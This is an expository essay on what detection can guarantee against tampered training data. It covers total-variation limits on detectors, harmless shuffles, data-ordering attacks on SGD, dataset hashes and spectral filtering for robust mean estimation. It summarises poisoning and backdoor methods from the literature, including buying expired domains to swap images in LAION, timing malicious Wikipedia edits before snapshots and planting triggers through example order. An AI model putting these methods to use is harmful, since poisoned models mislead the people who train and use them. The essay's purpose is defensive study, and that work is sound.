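# What detection can and cannot guarantee against tampered data

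## The argument: why no detector can catch every change

Data tampering is any deliberate change to a dataset before a learner uses it. A learner is any procedure that turns data into a result, such as a formula for an average, a program that fits a line, or the training run of a neural network. Tampering with a model's training data is usually called data poisoning. The adversary, the person who makes the change, may want the model to do badly in general, to get one particular case wrong, or to behave normally except when an input carries a secret mark.

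Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with training data, because few people who train large models write or photograph the material themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), lists several methods. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for harvesting programs to collect, or send bad samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images. That share had often been enough for earlier poisoning attacks. The collection contains captions and the web addresses of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Some of those addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy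 and use to serve new pictures.

Even the best inspection of the data alone cannot guarantee catching every change, though inspection is an obvious defence against tampering. The proof takes only a few lines once the terms are defined.

### Detectors, filters and the adversary's budget

A detector is a procedure that takes a dataset and either raises an alarm about the dataset as a whole or does not. Its false alarm rate, α, is the probability that it raises an alarm on data that nobody has tampered with. A filter works on individual examples, removing some or giving them less weight before or during learning.

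Detecting that a dataset has been tampered with and identifying the planted examples are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a case where a planted example may look much like a genuine one, but a few per cent of such examples, each leaning slightly the same way, shift the average of the whole set. A detector may then have good reason to raise an alarm even though no single example looks suspicious.

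The standard probability model of data is a source that produces examples at random, each independent of the others, like rolls of a die. The source's distribution lists every possible example with its probability. A whole dataset also has a distribution. For a hundred rolls of a die, it gives the probability of every possible sequence of a hundred numbers. The argument below is about distributions of whole datasets because a detector receives a whole dataset.

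The adversary also needs rules. Most of the theory uses a model called strong contamination, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define roughly as follows:

1. The source yields n genuine examples.
2. The adversary inspects all of them, removes up to εn, and puts anything at all in their place.
3. The learner receives the resulting n examples, with no mark on the changed ones.

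The number ε is the fraction of examples the adversary may change. With a thousand examples and ε = 0.01, the adversary may rewrite ten after reading all thousand. In *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Bahng and Zhang (2026) add that the adversary knows which algorithm the learner will run and has unlimited computing power. They also explain that ε has to stay below one half because an adversary who controls half the data can make it an equal mix of two sources, and then nothing in the data shows which half is genuine.

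Terminology varies between papers. Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination" as a synonym for strong contamination, whereas Diakonikolas and Kane reserve the term for a much weaker adversary, who mixes in examples from a fixed noise distribution without having seen the genuine ones. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) lists "nasty noise" as another name for the strong model.

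### Measuring how different two distributions are

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

For a single toss, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1, the difference in their chances of heads. For a hundred tosses, the distance is about 0.685. The event "at least 56 heads" has probability 13.6% with the fair coin and 82.1% with the biased one, and no other event separates the two datasets better. The distance approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows, so even a slight bias in each example becomes clear in a large enough dataset.

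Blanc and colleagues give two equivalent readings of this number. It is the advantage of the best possible test for telling the two distributions apart. It is also the probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when they are paired to agree as often as possible. Statisticians call such a pairing a coupling. The coins show how the second reading applies to tampering. An adversary who turns one tail in five into a head makes a fair coin look like the 60% coin. This alters one toss in ten on average, which is the distance for a single toss.

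The distance does not measure how many entries were changed. Suppose a file lists people's heights in random order. Changing one entry to 400 metres gives a distance of 1, because no untampered file would contain that height. Shuffling the file moves nearly every entry but gives a distance of 0, because the order was already random.

### Changes that leave no trace

The shuffle is one of several moves open to an adversary that leave the distribution of the dataset exactly as it was.

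The simplest way for an adversary to evade detection is to change nothing, which strong contamination allows because it permits anywhere from zero to εn replacements. This is arguably not tampering, but two real changes also evade detection.

One such change is to reorder the examples. If they are independent draws from one source, the probability of getting a and then b is p(a) × p(b), which is also the probability of getting b and then a. The same holds for any number of examples in any order, so the sequence is called exchangeable. The adversary has to choose the new order without regard to the values, because a random source is very unlikely to produce, for example, a file of heights sorted from short to tall. Some learners also give different results when the order changes. If the rules count each moved example as tampered, the adversary can swap only a few.

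The other is to pick up to εn positions, again without regard to their contents, and replace the examples there with fresh draws from the same source. Every example in the resulting file, old or new, is an independent draw from that source, so the file's distribution is unchanged. The choice of positions must ignore the contents here too, because an adversary who rerolled every six in a list of die rolls would leave sixes at a rate of one in 36, which anyone could detect by counting them.

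Such a change is an undetectable harmless attack. It is harmless because datasets with the same distribution give a learner results with the same distribution. In a single instance, the fresh draws may give a worse average than the discarded ones would have, but they are equally likely to give a better one.

What does a detector do with such a file? Write P for the distribution of the untampered dataset and Q for that of the tampered one, and let R be the collection of all datasets on which the detector raises an alarm. By definition P gives R the probability α. By the definition of total variation distance, Q cannot give R a probability that differs from α by more than the distance between P and Q. Hence

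alarm rate on tampered data ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

For the blind shuffle and the blind replacement the distance is zero, so the alarm rate is exactly α. A detector that raises false alarms on 1% of clean datasets will also flag a shuffled one 1% of the time. To flag it 99% of the time, the detector would have to flag 99% of clean datasets as well. This holds however much computing power the detector has, even if its designer knows the source perfectly or builds in some randomness. The adversary needs hardly any of the power that strong contamination grants, since it doesn't have to see the values or know anything about the learner.

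The bound also applies to changes that leave a trace. In the coin example, a detector that raises an alarm at 56 heads or more has a false alarm rate of 13.6% and catches the biased coin 82.1% of the time, which is the most the bound allows (13.6 plus 68.5). A detector with fewer false alarms may fall well short of the bound. If the alarm is set at 59 heads, the false alarm rate drops to 4.4%, and the detector catches the biased coin 62% of the time, although the bound would allow about 73%.

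### A promise that can be kept

Requiring a detector to catch all tampering is therefore a mistake. Under that requirement, a detector fails if it misses even a harmless change, and the attack that makes the requirement impossible to meet is a blind shuffle, which leaves nobody worse off.

Diakonikolas and Kane come closest to stating this in print when they explain how to estimate an average from contaminated points in many dimensions. In d dimensions, genuine points typically lie about √d from the true average. An adversary can place false points at that same distance in random directions. It may then be impossible to tell them from genuine ones, but their errors largely cancel and the average barely moves. If the adversary instead places them all in one direction, the average can move by something like ε√d, but the data then spread abnormally far in that direction, which a computation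 can detect. They write that only the "consequential outliers" need to be detected.

The same thought, made general, gives the minor-or-detectable guarantee. Fix a tampered share ε and a family of sources that the data might come from. A learner that may either raise an alarm or return a result has the guarantee, with error ρ and failure probability δ, if two conditions hold for every source in the family:

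- On untampered data, the probability of an alarm is at most α.
- Whatever an adversary does within the tampered share, the probability that the learner raises no alarm and returns a result that is wrong by more than ρ is at most δ.

For the heights, α and δ are both 1% and ρ is half a centimetre. Clean files therefore set off an alarm at most 1% of the time, and no adversary has more than a 1% chance of producing an average that is off by more than half a centimetre without setting off an alarm.

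Without the limit on false alarms, a learner that raised an alarm on every dataset would meet the guarantee with ρ and δ both at zero, but would be useless. A learner could also meet the guarantee by never raising an alarm and setting ρ so large that every answer falls within it, so the guarantee is more useful when ρ is smaller.

Together, the two conditions require the learner to return a result within ρ on clean data, without an alarm, with probability at least 1 − α − δ, because the adversary may choose to do nothing. The same is true of a blindly shuffled file. If a change moves the distribution of the dataset by a distance t, the alarm-rate bound implies that this probability is still at least 1 − α − δ − t, so the learner must tolerate changes it cannot detect.

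Whether such learners exist, and with what ρ, depends on whether some changes are both undetectable and harmful. The alarm-rate bound seems at first to rule out such changes, because it holds for any event, not only alarms. Applied to the event that the learner's result is badly wrong, it shows that a change at distance t can raise the chance of a bad result by at most t. If tampering raises that chance by a large amount, the distance must be at least that large, and some test can use it to detect the tampering.

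Blanc and colleagues, making a different point, describe a procedure that accepts a run of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. On a million clean tosses, it accepts about 1% of the time. An adversary who sees the tosses can make it accept every time by changing at most 50 of them. This change is small compared with the chance variation in the number of heads, which has a standard deviation of 500, so the data seem fine by the usual checks. Yet an alarm that goes off whenever the number of heads is a multiple of 100 always catches this adversary, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

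This alarm depends on knowing that the coin is fair, and anyone who knew a source that well would not need to learn about it from data. A usable detector must keep false alarms rare for every source in the family. But tampered data from one source may look just like clean data from another, and then some error is unavoidable. Even when a test would work in principle, people may not be able to find or run it.

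Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) take a more hopeful view in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They study attacks that plant a trigger, such as a small coloured patch that makes an image classifier mistake military jets for airliners. They present a proof that such attacks are always detectable if they are effective, even when the adversary has unlimited computing power. The harmless attack does not contradict this result, which covers only attacks that work. But the proof promises only that detection will be better than guessing, and a detector that flagged 51% of poisoned datasets and 50% of clean ones would meet that standard. Part of their argument is that a poisoned dataset cannot be statistically independent of the clean one. Dependence alone is weak evidence that tampering is visible, because a shuffled copy depends entirely on its original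 but looks no different from any other clean file.

### What a record made beforehand changes

The argument so far assumes that the detector sees only the data, and only after the adversary has had access to them. It does not apply if the detector also has a record made before then.

The usual record is a cryptographic hash. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short string, the digest, and any change to the file will very probably produce a different digest, as Barker notes in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, an early edition of the US government's specification. If someone computes the digest of the whole dataset before the adversary arrives and keeps it out of the adversary's reach, a later comparison exposes even a single swapped pair. The alarm-rate bound still holds, but it now applies to the file and digest together. Because the two always match on untampered data and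 almost never match after a shuffle, the distance rises from 0 for the file alone to nearly 1 for the file with its digest.

A hash can reveal changes only in the data it covers. Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maintainers of image collections publish a digest for every picture, so that a downloader can discard any picture that has changed since the maintainer saw it. This stops someone who buys a lapsed domain from substituting altered pictures, and six of the ten collections they studied now publish such digests. But digests of single pictures don't record the order of the list, so only a digest of the list itself would reveal a reshuffle.

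Hashes also raise false alarms, because most changes to a file are innocent. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, with the files at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match. A downloader who enforced the check would discard more than 60% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small alterations, would keep more of them, but an adversary can craft a poisoned image that passes such a check.

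A hash also doesn't help if the data were already bad when someone recorded the hash. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its text, which many people use to train language models, and the program that makes them works through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues studied public edit histories, without making any edits themselves, and found that an adversary could predict when the program would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour, and insert a malicious edit shortly before. They conservatively estimated that such edits would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, leaving aside obstacles such as limits on how fast one person may edit. An editor might undo the damage an hour later, but the snapshot would still contain the bad text, and checking the snapshot against its hash would not reveal it.

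For this case, they propose delaying the snapshot and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. By their figures, moderators undo about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Official advice also treats the two problems separately. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and other partners, recommends hashes to detect changes in storage and transmission. For problems already present when the data arrive, it tells organisations to check where the data come from and verify, as far as possible, that they contain nothing malicious before taking them in.

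## Reordering the examples: harmless to some learners, harmful to others

An adversary can shuffle the examples blindly, or read them first and choose an order for its effect. A chosen order leaves every example present and unaltered, but some learners give much worse results with it, while others give exactly the same result as before.

### Learners that ignore order

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls a sequence of random examples exchangeable if every rearrangement of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent. An ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely, but "ace, then king" is as likely as "king, then ace". Likewise, shuffling a file uniformly at random makes its sequence of examples exchangeable,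 no matter what the file contains or who wrote it.

Exchangeability is a property of the data. Indifference to order is a property of the learner, and an average has it, because (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n stays the same when the terms change places. So does a learner that returns the setting w with the smallest total training error,

ℓ(w, z₁) + ℓ(w, z₂) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ),

where ℓ(w, z) is the error of setting w on example z. Reordering the terms leaves the total unchanged for every w, so the same w still has the smallest total. (If several settings tie, the rule for choosing among them has to ignore order too, and on a real computer the rounding may differ in the last digits.) For these learners a reshuffle is harmless in a stronger sense than before. The result is identical on this very file, even if the adversary chose the order with the worst intentions.

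Formal models of tampering often treat the order of examples as carrying no information. In Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, the adversary may replace up to b examples and then put the whole sequence in any order, and the reordering does not count toward b. In Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, the adversary replaces examples and then has to permute the dataset uniformly at random before releasing it. This difference doesn't affect a learner that computes an average, but it matters a good deal for one that depends on order, because a guarantee in the first model has to hold for the worst order, while a guarantee in the second need not cover orders the adversary chooses.

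### Learners that take the examples in turn

Suppose a learner estimates an average by keeping a running guess w and moving it halfway towards each new example x:

w ← w − 0.5(w − x).

A learner starts with the guess w = 0 and moves it halfway to each example it receives. In the order (0, 1), the guess stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. In the order (1, 0), it moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. The last example gets a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. If the learner receives fifty zeros and fifty ones in two separate blocks, its final guess is within 10⁻¹⁵ of the value in the second block.

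Order matters here because the step is fixed at 0.5. If the steps are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the guess is always the exact average of the examples so far. Their order then makes no difference, but there is no equally easy fix for neural networks.

The halving rule is a simple version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The learner takes a small group of examples, called a batch, computes how the error on it would change with each of the network's parameters (the gradient), and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) write out the effect of one whole pass through the data. To a first approximation, the parameters change by −η times the sum of all the batches' gradients, where η is the step size, and this sum is the same in any order.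 The next term, which does depend on the order, is η² times a sum over pairs of batches, in which the curvature of the later batch's error multiplies the gradient of the earlier one's.

In the example with 0 and 1, the first part is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5 in either order. The second part is −0.25 times whichever example came first, so it is 0 for (0, 1) and −0.25 for (1, 0). This accounts for the entire difference between the two answers.

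Smaller steps shrink each pair's contribution, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that under random shuffling these contributions point in random directions and mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A consistent order can make them add up instead.

### Attacks that change only the order

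Shumailov and colleagues tested how much an adversary could do by reordering clean data. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on which their classifier normally reached 90.5% test accuracy. When the adversary could move individual pictures between batches, the best accuracy was 26% to 31%, depending on the order. The classifier reached that accuracy in the first pass, while the adversary was still preparing, and did little better than guessing in later passes. Moving whole batches without changing their contents did less damage, leaving accuracy at 78% to 80%.

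Results were less consistent on a text task, sorting news articles by topic. Three of the four orders that mixed examples between batches cut accuracy from 91% to between 57% and 66%, but the fourth lowered it by less than two points. Reordering whole batches made almost no difference. In another experiment on images, the adversary controlled the order only during the tenth pass, and the effect lasted for more than 90 passes.

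Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger. With one trigger, the classifier gave the adversary's chosen answer on 91% of triggered images if the adversary could inspect the model, and on 68% if not. Conventional poisoning with altered pictures had a success rate above 99%. The first two figures varied widely with the answer the adversary wanted (standard deviations of 13 and 19 points), and the success rate with a second trigger never exceeded 34%. The adversary also chose which clean examples appeared and how often, so order alone does not explain the backdoor result.

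*Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, questioned whether an adversary would realistically control only the order of the examples, since anyone able to change the order could presumably change the data as well. Commenters answered that someone could have one ability without the other. The order often depends on a program's random seed, and a person who can influence the seed may have no access to the examples. A changed example is also easy to find by comparison with the original, whereas few people check the order. A digest of the stored list doesn't guarantee the order used in training, because the training program may later read the examples in a different order.

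Later experiments disagree about the size of the effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (*Let the Neurons Die*, 2026) studied a much weaker adversary, who chose only which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits came first. After five passes through the data, the network's accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They ran each condition once, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

LeDoux found that the order of training examples had a large effect on a narrow task, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 9,973 as hours wrap around at 12. The network trained on 0.3% of the possible problems. When the examples were reshuffled before every pass, it answered 0.30% of test problems correctly after 5,000 passes. With either of two fixed orders of the same examples, it reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes, and with a third it didn't learn at all. One of the two successful orders was random but stayed the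 same in every pass. Order can therefore help as well as harm, at least on a task with this much hidden structure.

Most of the evidence on language models concerns ordinary orders, not malicious ones. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models memorise later batches better than earlier ones, and the halving rule favours later examples in the same way. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model was trained on six datasets one after another and then on all six mixed together for 30 passes. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could still distinguish items in the first dataset from items in the sixth with 60% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The order therefore left a detectable trace, but this does not show that it harmed the model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random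 order with three sorted ones and found that the differences in training stability narrowed in larger models. These results do not show how much harm the worst order could do to a large language model.

Order also matters when a language model learns from worked examples in its prompt. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, two to six examples and tried every order. They counted an attack as successful if the worst order's score was at most half the average over all orders. The attack succeeded on more than 50% of test items in one task and more than 80% in another.

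### Shuffling by the learner

Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on the learner. The order (1, 0) spoils the halving rule's answer but doesn't affect an average. A defender can therefore change the learner without trying to detect tampering.

The usual fix is for the learner to shuffle the examples itself, using random numbers that the adversary can neither predict nor influence. Whatever order the n examples arrive in, a uniform shuffle produces each of the n! possible orders with probability 1/n!, so the result has the same distribution as if the adversary had left the order alone. With the examples 0 and 1, the halving rule then gives 0.5 or 0.25 with equal probability, whichever order the adversary sent. The shuffle removes the effect of the adversary's reordering without detecting it, but the rule is still a poor way to estimate an average.

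The shuffle has to come after the last point the adversary can reach, which may be the storage system or the software that loads the data. The seed also needs protection, because an adversary who knows it in advance can arrange the file so that the shuffle produces the harmful order. Shumailov and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which also fails when its random numbers are bad, and they want developers to be able to show where the randomness in training came from.

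When the person running the training is the suspect, an auditor needs a way to check the order of the examples. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose computing the seed that sets this order from a hash of the dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated order. An auditor who has the data can recompute the order and test whether saved copies of the model are consistent with it. The trainer can still try some four billion numbers and keep the most convenient order, but has practically no chance of getting a particular order designed in advance. Choi and colleagues offer the scheme as a set of practical checks, without a proof that it is secure.

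*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also derives the order of the examples from a commitment to the data, and notes that this stops ordering attacks but not data poisoning. For example, Li and colleagues poisoned the 60,000 digits by adding 200 artificial images before the learner shuffled. In most runs, accuracy after five passes was 86% to 88% instead of about 96%.

### When a chosen order shows

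Putting exchangeable data in a random order leaves no detectable trace, but putting it in a chosen order may. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, test for such traces with imaginary bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, as each example arrives, bets on how unusual it will be compared with the earlier ones. If the sequence is exchangeable, no strategy gains on average, and the chance of ever reaching a capital of C is at most 1/C.

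The test was run on 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal codes. One strategy finished with 2.0 × 10¹⁰ on the digits in their original order, and with about 0.01 after they were randomly shuffled. Nobody had tampered with the file, which lists a training set followed by a somewhat different test set. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) uses the same digits to illustrate that real examples are seldom exactly exchangeable. An alarm from such a test is good evidence that the order is not random, but weak evidence of tampering.

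*DOMIC* (2026) gives a short proof that any such test is also limited in how many orders it can catch. Since a uniformly shuffled file is exchangeable, a test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below α on all exchangeable data can flag at most a fraction α of the file's possible orders. Five different examples have 120 orders, so a test with α = 5% can flag at most six of them. An adversary who knows which orders it flags can look for a harmful one among the at least 114 others.

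However, the defender can choose the six with harm in mind. As *DOMIC* notes, comparing a file with random reorderings of itself is a valid test for any quantity computed from the data. That quantity can be the learner's error. The defender trains once on the file as it arrived and 99 times on random reorderings, measures each result on trusted data (examples the adversary could not have changed), and raises an alarm if the original order did worst. If the original order was random, a false alarm happens at most 1% of the time. An order so bad that only one random order in 10,000 does as much harm has about a 1% chance of escaping detection. For changes of order, this gives a minor-or-detectable guarantee, with harm measured relative to random orders.

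This guarantee requires 99 reshuffled training runs, which is excessive because any one of them already gives a result free of the adversary's ordering. Comparing accuracy would probably also miss a backdoor. The backdoored classifiers that Shumailov and colleagues trained were roughly 78% to 83% accurate on ordinary inputs, against 80% to 82% for normal training. A learner that does its own shuffling and uses every example once in each pass removes that adversary's control over both the order and the selection. This takes one training run and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

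## Estimating an average: a filter that makes harmful changes visible

Shuffling protects a learner from a harmful order, but not from examples whose contents an adversary has rewritten. For estimating an average, a theorem shows that any change within the tampered share, including rewritten contents, either moves the result only slightly or leaves a mark that a fairly quick computation can find.

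Estimating an average from tampered data is easy when each example is a single number, such as a height, because the learner can drop the largest and smallest few per cent. It becomes hard when each example is a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. An example with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space.

In this example, the data has n = 1,000,000 points with d = 10,000 coordinates each, and the adversary may rewrite a fraction ε = 0.01 of them, or 10,000 points. The genuine points come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) source, in which each coordinate varies independently around its true average with a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. All the true averages are zero, but the learner doesn't know this. The error is the straight-line distance between the learner's answer and the true average. Even without tampering, the average of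 n points is off by about √(d/n), which is 0.1 here.

### Why removing distant points fails

A genuine point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of d squares, each averaging 1. The distance is therefore about √d, or 100, and for nearly every genuine point it is between 97 and 103. A rule that removes distant points needs a cut-off above that range, or it will remove much of the genuine data.

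Now suppose the adversary replaces 10,000 points with the point (1, 1, …, 1). Its distance from the centre is √10,000 = 100, the same as for a genuine point. No single coordinate looks odd either, since about a third of genuine coordinates are further than 1 from their average. But the planted points all lie in the same direction from the centre, so they move the average of every coordinate by 0.01. Over 10,000 coordinates, this adds up to a distance of 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, which is ten times the error from chance, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The University of Washington lecture notes *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) show that, in general, the adversary can cause an error of order ε√d whatever distance cut-off the learner picks.

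The adversary can vary the ten thousand planted points, which would be easy to find if they were identical. If each of their coordinates is 0.7 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, no two points are alike, but they still lie about 100 from the centre and still move the average by 0.7.

The median, which resists outliers well in one dimension, does no better. With 1% of the points at (1, 1, …, 1), the median of each coordinate moves by about 0.0127, so the point formed from these medians is off by 1.27, more than the plain average. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also err by order ε√d. The Tukey median, a more elaborate generalisation, keeps the error at order ε in any dimension but is NP-hard to compute in general.

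The planted points are easy to detect along the diagonal, the line from the centre through (1, 1, …, 1). The genuine points' positions along this line follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, while the planted points all lie at 100. The planted points therefore raise the variance along the diagonal from 1 to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or about 100.

### Small variance means small damage

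If an adversary moves a share ε of the points a distance t in one direction, the average shifts by εt, but the variance in that direction grows by about εt². To shift the average by s, the adversary needs t = s/ε, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.01, a shift of 1.0 adds about 100 to the variance. If the excess variance is at most 1, the moved points can shift the average by at most about 0.10.

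A lemma that Bahng and Zhang call the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation makes this precise for any adversary, including one who both deletes genuine points and plants false ones. If two random variables each have variance at most σ² and their distributions are within total variation distance ε, then their means differ by at most 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is about 2σ√ε for small ε.

The proof uses the coupling reading of total variation distance. Pair Y and Z so that they differ with probability at most ε, and write D = Y − Z. Let Δ be the difference between the two means, which is the mean of D. Let I be 1 when Y and Z differ and 0 when they agree, so that D = D × I. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the squared mean of a product by the product of the mean squares:

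Δ² = (E[D × I])² ≤ E[D²] × E[I²] ≤ E[D²] × ε.

The mean square of D is its variance plus Δ². This variance is at most 4σ², because the standard deviation of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard deviations. So Δ² ≤ ε(4σ² + Δ²), and solving for Δ gives the bound.

The factor of 2 allows for an adversary who deletes genuine points far out on one side and adds false ones far out on the other. Gaussian data contain few points that far out, so deleting the most extreme 1% on one side moves the average by only about 0.027. In the example, deleting and adding points together therefore move the average by about 0.13.

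The lemma concerns single numbers, but it extends to any number of dimensions. Projecting all the points onto the line through the two averages being compared keeps the distance between those averages the same, so the lemma bounds that distance. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. However, since nobody knows the line's direction in advance, the variance has to be small in every direction.

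One could therefore search for a subset containing 99% of the points whose variance is small in every direction, and return the subset's average. This search is infeasible because even with a thousand points, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to drop ten.

### The filter, step by step

Around 2016 two groups found methods that avoid both the exhaustive search and the error that grows with dimension. One of these methods is the spectral filter ("spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix). The University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) sets out a simple version, in which every point starts with weight 1/n:

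1. Compute the weighted average of the points and their covariance matrix, a d × d table from which the variance in any direction follows.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is greatest. This direction is the matrix's top eigenvector, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue. Standard routines find a good approximation without trying directions one by one.
3. If that variance is below a threshold fixed in advance, stop and return the weighted average.
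4. Otherwise, give each point a score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction. Multiply its weight by 1 − (score ÷ highest score), and go back to step 1.

In the first round of the example, the filter finds the diagonal, along which the variance is about 100. The current average has moved to 1 along the diagonal, so the planted points are 99 away and score 9,801. This is essentially the highest score, so their weight drops to zero. Genuine points score 2 on average and lose about 0.02% of their weight. In the second round, the average is back near the centre and no direction has a variance much above 1.2, so the filter stops.

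Each round deals with only one direction, so an adversary can slow the filter by spreading the planted points over many directions at right angles to each other. The simple version can take up to 2εn + 1 rounds, or 20,001 in the example. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* describes a filter that scores each point on all the high-variance directions at once, which makes the running time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

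The filter is still a standard tool. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) builds on it for problems where only a few coordinates at a time count towards the error.

### Why each round removes more bad data than good

The filter reduces each point's weight in proportion to its score. The weighted sum of the scores equals the variance in the chosen direction, because variance is an average of squared distances. So the group of points that contributes more to that variance also loses more weight.

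The genuine points contribute in two ways. They have their own spread around their own average, which the proof takes to be at most 2, leaving some room for chance. They also contribute the square of the gap between their average and the current, distorted one, and the key lemma limits this gap. When the variance is 100 and ε is 0.01, the version of the lemma in the University of Washington notes puts the gap at no more than about 1.7, whose square is 3. Genuine points therefore account for at most 5 of the 100, and planted points for at least 95. (In the worked example the true figures are 2 and 98.)

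The same reasoning covers later rounds. The planted points start with 1% of the total weight, so they can lose no more than that. The genuine points lose less than the planted ones in every round, so they lose less than 1% altogether, however long the filter runs. The weighted data therefore stay within about 2% of the genuine data, which is close enough for the lemma to apply in the next round.

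This argument requires the variance to exceed some threshold, because otherwise the genuine points' ordinary spread would make up most of the variance. The notes give 11 as a sufficient threshold for every ε up to 0.1. That looks like a slip, since the inequality they use requires about 75 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, however, a threshold of 5 is enough.

A small change to the scores allows a lower threshold. Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) scores only the εn points that lie furthest out. If the variance along some direction is 2, the planted points must contribute about 1 of it, while the most extreme 1% of genuine points contribute only about 0.08. The planted points therefore still lose far more weight than the genuine ones.

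Instead of reducing weights, the learner can delete points at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. On average this deletes more planted points than genuine ones, though not necessarily in every round. The chapter proves that, with probability at least 2/3, the number of deleted genuine points plus the number of surviving planted ones never exceeds 3εn. If the learner decides on each point independently, the chance of failure becomes exponentially small in εn. The random version also tends to be faster in practice because it usually deletes several points per round, and on real datasets it often finishes after a few rounds.

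### What the filter certifies

Planted points may remain when the filter stops. Suppose the adversary takes 10,000 genuine points and moves each by 2 along the diagonal. The average shifts by 0.02, a fifth of the error from chance, and the variance rises from 1 to 1.04. The filter stops at once and keeps all of these points. It could not have separated them from the genuine points anyway, because a cut at 2 along the diagonal would remove about 5,000 planted points and more than 22,000 genuine ones.

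What the filter certifies is a property of the average. If no direction has excess variance, any tampered points still in the data cannot matter much. The University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) gives an explicit bound for data that the filter has not yet touched. If the genuine points have variance at most C in every direction, and the greatest variance in the data as received is V, then the average is within

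(√(2Cε) + √(εV)) / (1 − ε)

of the average of the genuine points. With C = 1, V = 2 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.29, whatever the adversary did. Apart from ε and C, which the learner has to assume, everything in the formula comes from the data.

This certificate gives the minor-or-detectable guarantee directly. Suppose a learner raises an alarm if the greatest variance exceeds 2, and otherwise returns the plain average. In a clean file of a million Gaussian points, the greatest variance is about 1.21 and barely fluctuates, so false alarms almost never happen. If there is no alarm, tampering has moved the average by at most 0.2, and chance adds another 0.1. The guarantee therefore holds with ρ = 0.3 and tiny values of α and δ.

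When the simple learner would raise an alarm and stop, the filter instead uses the suspicious direction to repair the data, and it always returns an answer.

The difference matters for sources with heavier tails. Consider all sources whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, with no other restriction. One of them produces a point with every coordinate zero, except that once in a million draws a single coordinate, chosen at random, is 100,000. The variance of each coordinate is just under 1. But a clean file of a million points has a 63% chance of containing at least one such outlier, which alone raises the file's variance along that coordinate to 10,000. A learner that raised an alarm whenever the variance was high would do so on most clean files from this source. The filter deletes the outlier as if an adversary had planted it, and returns an answer very close to the truth.

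The filter discards some good data when it makes its repairs, and according to the textbook chapter, this is unavoidable. An early method for the related problem of separating two classes under malicious noise removed only points that were certainly outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

### What the learner must know beforehand

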